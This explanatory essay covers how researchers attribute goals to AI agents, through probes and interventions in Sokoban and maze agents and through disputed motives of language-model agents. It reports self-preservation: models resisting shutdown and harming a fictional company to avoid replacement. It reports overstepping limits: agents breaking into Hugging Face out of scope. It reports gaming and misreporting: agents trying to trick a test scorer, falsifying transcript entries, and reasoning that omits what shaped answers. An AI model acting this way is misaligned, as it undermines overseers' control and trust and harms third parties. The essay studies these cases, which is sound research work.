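The search covers only the variables the analyst gives it. In CoinRun, a program given the agent's position could discover that the agent heads right. If the analyst had recorded only whether the agent got the coin, the program could compare wanting the coin with avoiding it or not caring about it, but it could not consider reaching the end of the level as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network might one day reveal which variables matter, though in 2024 they considered such work to be at an early stage.

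## Looking for goals and plans inside the network

Moving the coin could not show what controlled the CoinRun agent. According to the causal theory of action, a goal explanation is correct only if a representation of the goal inside the agent caused the action. Researchers can look for such a representation directly in a neural network because they can read and overwrite any number inside it. They need to find information about the goal, or about the route to it, and then show that changing this information changes the action. They have done both with networks that play Sokoban, but with a language model in simple mazes they have found the information without showing that the model uses it.

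### Reading and rewriting

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. To build a probe, a researcher records the activations in many situations, labels each record with the fact she is interested in, and trains a simple model to predict the label from the activations. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the probe also answers correctly in new situations, the activations contain information about that fact.

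Even when a probe finds information in a network, the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that such information can be left over from earlier processing. Suppose the network in the car that brakes for a lamp has one unit that becomes active when a pedestrian is ahead and another that becomes active when the lamp lights up, and only the lamp unit affects the brakes. A probe could detect pedestrians perfectly, which would seem to support the explanation that the car stops to let people cross. But the car still brakes if a researcher sets the pedestrian unit to zero while someone is crossing, and it drives on if she sets the lamp unit to zero.

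In real networks too, the information a probe can read can differ from the information the network uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which removing information that a probe could read well did little harm to the network's performance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in networks that count objects in images. A probe could read the count from some late activations that had no effect on the answer, but could read little from some earlier ones that changed it. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that both a probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

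Interventions can mislead too, since a large enough disturbance will change what any network does. A convincing intervention produces the specific new action the explanation predicts, and does so more often than random changes of the same size do.

### The planned moves of a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle also used in the goal-recognition studies. The agent is "model-free", meaning nobody gave it a model of the game to plan with. It learned by trial and error to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. Its network has three layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

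The researchers trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

Both facts are about the future, so the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the game. Each main probe received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. Other probes, which received the board instead of the network's activations, did far worse. This makes it unlikely that the main probes were solving the puzzle themselves.

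When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. In some examples, a longer route replaced a direct one that was blocked. In others, a box's route switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues treat this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but a few selected examples can't show how often it happens.

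To test the effect of extra computation, researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of 1000 games, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved over these updates. Versions of the network saved early in training gained little from the extra time, and the benefit grew as the probes became better at reading the plan.

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent takes by default, and a long one. To intervene, they changed the activations for squares on the short route towards the pattern that the probe classifies as "never", and changed those for one square on the long route towards the pattern for the direction they wanted. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested this on 200 levels in which the agent had to walk one of the routes and 200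 in which it had to push a box along one.

| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random changes | Box takes the long route | Same, with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes also often succeeded, and their success varied widely between sets, so the evidence for box routes in the first layer is modest. In the third layer, the evidence is strong for both kinds of route.

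### Information that barely affects the moves

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own network of the same design and tested it on hard puzzles instead of specially built ones. They report how well each probe could read a fact, and how often changing that fact in the network changed the agent's behaviour to match. They measure reading with F1, which is 100 for a probe that finds every real case and raises no false alarms.

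| What the probe predicts | Reading (F1) | Intervention worked, on average | Intervention worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last column counts a success if any of several attempts worked. For boxes, this means the researchers could send the box in at least one of the three other directions without getting it stuck. They added this measure because the agent tended to resist changes that would push a box into an obvious dead end.

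The interventions show that only the directions of the boxes have a strong effect, although the probe results alone would suggest that the next box matters about as much as the agent's own direction and nearly as much as the directions of the boxes. The box probe also correctly predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

Differences between the experiments may explain why Taufeeque and colleagues got a figure of 7.1% for the agent's direction, while Bush and colleagues had success rates above 90%. Bush and colleagues used simpler levels and blocked a whole route at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square, and found that the network usually went back to a better plan when they stopped intervening.

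The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this gives the network time to work on its plan, though a viewer would probably call it pointless. The box probe's score is lower when a circle begins than at comparable moments (51 against 68), and it then rises faster than usual. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles and raised the share of puzzles it solved by 4.7%. When the researchers trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still, the agents replaced many of their circles with waiting.

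"It walks in circles in order to gain time" is a good explanation by Wright's condition, since training appears to have kept the habit because of what it achieves. A causal theorist would also want the network to represent needing more time, and nobody has shown that it does.

### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did not use probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's three layers contain 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that store future moves. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right.

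Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Changing the channels also steered the agent better than using probes had. The success rate was 86.3% with the box channels, compared with 82.5% with the box probe, and 53.2% with the agent channels, compared with 20.7% with the agent probe. The researchers conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

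They then worked out from the network's weights how it builds a plan:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It lengthens these pieces a little with each update, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, the path with the higher value suppresses the other.

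They found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately.

This is the best evidence so far for explanations such as "it pushed the box right in order to get it to the target". The network builds the path from several places, including the target's position, and the path determines the push. Target positions also vary between levels, so the network couldn't succeed by learning one fixed destination, as the CoinRun agent did. However, the evidence for the target's role comes mainly from the weights. The interventions changed the route to a goal, but the probe for the next target, which came closest to the goal itself, had almost no effect.

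The mechanism also shows how a goal explanation can predict well and still be wrong about the cause. The agent generally takes the shorter of two paths because the shorter path's two ends usually meet first. It seems natural to say that the agent chose a path because it was shorter, since its reward penalises every step, but the values in the channels contain no penalty for length. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

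The researchers argue that the network is a "mesa-optimiser", the term in AI safety research for a system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Their 2024 study was more cautious and reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the one with the highest value. Their later study found competing paths in the network and a way of choosing between them, which suggests that it searches in a weaker sense. Whether this makes it a mesa-optimiser depends on how much evaluation the term requires.

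### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. They asked it to move through a grid to a goal, one step at a time. The model received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and wrote out its reasoning before choosing each move. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and in layout from open rooms to mazes.

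The model's moves lay on a shortest route less often on harder grids. The share fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. If the model had relied on a habit such as "head right", these changes would have affected its performance.

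Other grids contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves took it closer to the key. In a third grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the model picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the instructions. "It went that way in order to reach the goal" is then an incomplete explanation, because the other route was equally short.

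The researchers next trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of the squares correctly, while a small neural network reached 75.7%. The reconstructed maps were blurred, nearly always marking the true goal square as the goal but also marking some of its neighbours. The single most likely goal square was on average less than two steps from the real one, but the maps showed walls poorly.

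Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using those from after. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly more often with the earlier activations, but still only 7.3% of the time. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

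The baseline for the plan probe is random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. This baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line, and a program that used only this pattern would also do better than random guessing.

### When the model and its map disagree

An agent may make a bad move because it is wrong about where things are. To test this, Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on the reconstructed maps as well as on the real grids. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. The CoinRun agent's run past the coin left the same doubt about whether its beliefs or its goal explained the failure. A probe offers independent evidence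 about what an agent believes.

However, the evidence here is weak. Some of the matches must be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open room. The match rate was highest on fairly open grids (88.4%) and lowest in mazes (37.4%), where luck should help least. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than they fitted the reconstructed maps (about 87% against 82.5%). So the model probably had better information about the grid than the probe could read, and some of the supposed false beliefs may be the probe's errors.

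When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps explained more moves than the real grid did. This is unsurprising because each added position makes more moves count as correct.

The interventions were inconclusive. Arghal and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They moved the agent or the goal, ran the model on the changed grid, and copied the resulting activations into a run on the original grid. Copying a single layer's activations at the positions they had examined, in the text just before the answer, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they copied every layer at once, either at the symbols for the grid or immediately before the answer.

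Copying every layer at the grid symbols is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model represents its goal. The information that the probes found might be a by-product, like the unused pedestrian unit in the car. It might also be spread so widely that changing it in one place isn't enough. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether this information causes the model's behaviour.

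### Trying hard and doing well

The same researchers gave up on grids with hidden squares because the model kept backtracking, running into walls and heading for known dead ends. Such failures are hard to interpret, because an agent can pursue a goal as well as it is able and still fail. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that separates pursuing a goal from being capable of reaching it:

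$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random actions}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{result of random actions}}$$

A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but each measurement is imprecise. The researchers first test the model on measuring alone. They then simulate a builder that makes the same measuring errors and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. They use the average height of its towers to estimate what the model could achieve.

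Suppose a model builds a tower from two of four blocks. Towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, and towers of the two tallest average 17 cm. A model that measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but whose towers average only 16.2 cm, scores (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67, because it has not used its full ability. A second model whose towers also average 16.2 cm scores 1 if it measures too poorly to build taller ones.

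In early 2025 tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them.

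Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only the goal in the instructions. A model with a low score may be pursuing another goal that its training encouraged, such as keeping its answers short. The method also assumes that a model tries at least as hard on the small tests as on the full task. Because it uses only behaviour, a high score doesn't show that anything inside the model represents the goal. The measure would complement probes and interventions by showing whether a lack of skill is enough to explain a failure.

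### Success without a plan

The Sokoban studies justify goal explanations for particular networks playing one puzzle, where the researchers could trace how a target led to a push. The case for GPT-OSS-20B is weaker and rests on behaviour and on information that the model may not use. Neither result extends to every agent that succeeds at its task. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents generally learn to plan.

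Contrary cases are easy to find. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict which words or parts of words a language model would produce later. In ordinary text, the predictions got steadily worse with distance, and eight places ahead they were no better than a method based only on how common each word was. The model may store its plans in a form that a linear probe can't detect, but fluent text alone is not evidence of a plan.

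A network can also contain a plan and not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess-playing network that looks ahead, but its learned preferences for certain moves can override the result. When that happens, "it moved there because it foresaw the attack" describes a calculation the network did perform, but the learned preferences produced the move.

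## Language-model agents whose motives are disputed

Researchers could alter the Sokoban players' stored plan and watch the moves change, but people who disagree about a commercial language model's motives can usually examine only what it did, what it wrote while reasoning, and sometimes what it does when someone changes its instructions and runs it again. Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for attributing goals to such agents.

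### Staying on or finishing the task

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be switched off. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that some models interfered with the shutdown. One explanation is self-preservation, that the models valued staying on for its own sake. In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) proposed a more mundane explanation, that the models had been given conflicting instructions. They were told to solve the problems and, in some versions, to accept a shutdown, but they couldn't do both, and the instructions didn't make clear which took priority.

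Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice arrives partway through the task, without warning | 7% |
| Instructions also say in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing a shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
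| The same, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any delay as a failure, even if the model would have complied a moment later, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

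Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may come from telling Gemini to carry on as normal rather than from the ranking of the instructions. The new instructions included this because Gemini had sometimes stopped responding altogether, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown.

Gemini's written reasoning fits the duller explanation. Whenever it failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs it also wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. (Another copy of Gemini did the classifying, and people checked a sample.)

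One commenter disputed that the instructions had been unclear, arguing that few people in a maths quiz would hide their pen if they had been told to let anyone who asked take it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because if a voice announced that picking up the key would end the game early, many players would assume that getting round the announcement was part of the puzzle.

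Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions, including one that said allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". These instructions reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's wording in their own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs, though still much better than no instruction. They take this sensitivity to wording as evidence against a strong drive to survive, but accept that the models could have a hidden, mild preference for staying on.

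Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Palisade also describes the models as resisting in order to complete the task, so the two groups largely agree about the goal. But one result fits poorly with the ambiguity explanation. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and normally outranks the user's requests. If models resist because they can't tell which instruction ranks higher, putting the shutdown instruction there should have made them more likely to obey it.

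A different objection is that, even if Rajamanoharan and Nanda were right, a model that works out for itself that it can't finish a task once it is switched off is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, because the same is true of almost any task. The commenter who raised this thought the model saw the advantage of staying on but gave more weight to an explicit instruction, and considered that a better description than "ambiguity". One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal, because a sentence in the instructions can override a goal the model adopted from those instructions but not one it carries from one situation to the next.

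Another of Anthropic's 2025 experiments is harder to explain by conflicting instructions. Most models still acted harmfully towards a fictional company when they had no assigned goal and faced only replacement by a model with the same priorities. *AI self-preservation is probably due to instruction* adds that the behaviour continued when Anthropic put explicit safety warnings in the instructions. Some models wrote that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it, while others doubted the claim about the new model or declared self-preservation critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

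### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), the motive first reported was to steal the solutions to the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, then examined the incident with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the program that marked their answers worked so that they could trick it.

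This explanation is preferable because solutions would have been of little use to many of the agents. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the test requires, and many agents had become very confident that their own task was impossible. Within hours they had also found a general way to produce the answers the test asked for. They held back from simply submitting these answers because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them.

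METR had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive they expressed. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in task solutions or in records of other agents' attempts in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want to see other attempts to learn how they had been marked. METR therefore demoted theft to a secondary explanation but didn't rule it out.

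The investigators had unusually rich records. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers over six days on the premises. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

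METR reports that many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes), so nobody could read them all. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, a model that had taken part in the incident, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not have time to inspect the classification of motives in detail, and they qualify their main finding about motive with the word "seemed". They say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones.

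Readers of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong objected that the inquiry covered only certain dates and a fixed list of questions, that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and that OpenAI had not let METR run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. The last restriction matters most for the question of motive, because it left METR with nothing to compare the transcripts to. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is not independent confirmation, since OpenAI says that METR and Redwood's assessment informed its own analysis.

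Unclear instructions explain less of the behaviour here than in the shutdown experiments. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and that none concluded the break-in was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

Helpfulness was the motive that surprised many readers. The language model found a wish to help other agents in 21 of the 100 transcripts, and some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. METR describes this as a general inclination to help peers, but there are simpler explanations. According to one of its researchers, OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases. Some agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Others had concluded that they couldn't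 pass, and one reasoned that a sacrifice was rational because its chance of passing was probably near zero. Testing whether such an agent is generous or merely has nothing to lose would require offering the same choice to an agent that still expects to pass.

METR did not examine how any of these motives arose in training, because that was outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI. Anthropic did look for a cause in training after cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, but it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning shown by one of them, Claude Mythos 5. It admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal a problem this severe.

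### What an agent writes about its reasons

The agents' belief about the scorer was false. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had got its answer, so the agents could have submitted what they had and passed. An observer who knew this and saw everything the agents did, but not their written reasoning, would see them do an enormous amount of work instead of submitting. By Csibra and Gergely's principle of rational action, she would conclude that passing can't be their goal, because nothing they do is a sensible way to reach it. The written reasoning reveals the mistaken belief that explains their actions.

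No amount of extra footage would have settled this for her. Written reasoning can also mention options the agent considered and dropped, or a goal it never reached. People who watched the Ms. Pac-Man clips had no written reasoning to read, and they identified the goal correctly only about half the time.

The explanation a language-model agent gives for an action is also model output, and it can be wrong about what caused the action. Training usually rewards a model for the result, not for an accurate account of how it was reached. Models also learn to write from people, who explain intentional actions by citing beliefs and desires, so they tend to produce explanations of that form whether or not anything inside them corresponds to those beliefs and desires.

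In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning gave other grounds for an answer that the hint had produced.

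The problem is smaller for complicated behaviour. A 2025 METR study used hints so complex that a model could hardly exploit them without working through the steps in writing, and the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them. A break-in that takes several days is similarly complex, so the transcripts are probably a good guide to what the agents were planning. They may be a worse guide to why an agent joined, because a model could add a short thought such as "This might tell us about the scorer" to a decision it was going to make anyway.

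There is some reason to trust the transcripts. The agents went to great trouble to hide from the scorer how they had got their answers, but METR noticed that they showed little interest in changing their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. If so, they had one less motive to mislead readers, though they could still make honest mistakes of the kind that Chen and colleagues found.

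*Why2Speak* cautions that training a model until its stated reasons match the correct ones doesn't show that it acts on those reasons either. It is safer to use written reasoning as a source of hypotheses. Gemini wrote that it needed to finish its task, so Rajamanoharan and Nanda let it finish first and found that its resistance disappeared. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of follow-up "model forensics" and argues for it because a bad action alone doesn't establish a bad motive.

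### Apes, mice and cheese

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) think researchers have been too quick to find motives in language models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare claims that AI systems scheme against their developers with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. For example, when a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, admirers concluded that she had invented a name for it, but she may have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace went through films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of the signs followed prompts from the teachers.

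Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: it relies too much on anecdotes, has too few control conditions, lacks a clear theory of what scheming is, and uses words such as "want" and "intend" that assume what the research is supposed to show. Their criticism applies to some of the evidence above more than the rest. METR's report counts motives as well as quoting vivid passages, but it has no control condition, and it relies on a language model to identify which motives the text expresses. The shutdown experiments do have controls, such as letting the model finish its task first, which serves the same purpose as testing the chimpanzee with no teacher in the room.

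Researchers can also put the same language model in the same situation a thousand times and change a single sentence, which was impossible with Washoe because she met the swan only once.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's activations. They mainly criticise maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how well a goal predicts an agent's choices, and discuss its standard example of a mouse looking for cheese.

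If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally useless, so the measure gives every mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is then the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that a particular mouse doesn't want cheese. That is true, but one can test the mouse again in a grid with cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of granularity is harder to avoid. For any goal an observer names, a more specific one fits the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem also applies to probes, since a researcher who looks for a goal in the activations must also decide how specifically to describe it.

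They also complain that the measure assumes a single agent in a world that doesn't react to it. If two mice want the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or failed to smell the cheese. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Nobody could work out the ideal behaviour for the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages before and during the attack on Hugging Face, then compare it with what they did.

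Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that any such score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept most of that, since he holds that the only objective fact about a description is how well it predicts. For example, if one observer says that a mouse wants cheese and another says that it wants food, offering the mouse bread would show which description predicts better.

### Setting rival goals against each other

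The bread example suggests a general reply to the sceptics. If two goals lead to different behaviour in some situation, a researcher can create that situation. To find out whether a tennis player cares about the margin, the researcher could offer her a choice between a safe narrow win and a risky large one. Choosing between two goals matters little in practice if they would never lead to different behaviour. Goals can be divided ever more finely, so some will always remain untested, but an engineer mostly needs to separate the ones with different consequences.

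The shutdown case allows a fairly clear comparison of the explanations. The table shows what each one predicts for the three versions in which Gemini complied every time.

| Explanation | Shutdown clearly comes first | The same, and the model will be wiped | Shutdown after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to stay on, whatever its instructions | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| It wants to finish the task, whatever its instructions | Resists | Resists | Complies |
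| It follows instructions but can't tell which comes first | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| It would like to stay on, but instructions outweigh this | Complies | Complies | Complies |

The results count heavily against the first two explanations, at least for the three models and the wording that Rajamanoharan and Nanda used. They can't rule out very rare resistance, because a model that resisted on average once in every 500 runs would have about a 14% chance of complying in all 1,000.

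The last two explanations make the same prediction in every column, which is why Rajamanoharan and Nanda say we can learn little from this environment about a mild wish to stay on. Detecting one would require a situation where the instructions leave the choice open and staying on doesn't help with any task. The commenter who made the comparison with a maths quiz also suggested training a goal into the model instead of stating it in the instructions, then testing whether the model resists a shutdown that would interfere with that goal. One of the researchers expected more resistance in that case.

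Palisade's results reveal a weakness in the ambiguity explanation. When a model resists despite a seemingly clear instruction, anyone who favours that explanation can say the instruction wasn't clear enough. If a new wording stops the resistance, that seems to confirm the explanation, but if the model still resists, they can say the same thing again. The observer who insisted that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin could protect that idea in the same way, by attributing one false belief after another to the agent. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what counts as clear, for example by asking people who haven't seen the results to rank the instructions by clarity.

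Researchers could run a similar test on the Hugging Face agents by truthfully telling a new group that the scorer checks only the final answer. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer in order to pass should then submit their answers and stop. Agents that wanted other agents' solutions for some further reason, or wanted to help their peers regardless of their own score, should carry on. But OpenAI has deactivated the main model and closed it even to its own researchers, so the test would have to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which was responsible for only about 5% of the activity and may have had different reasons for joining in.
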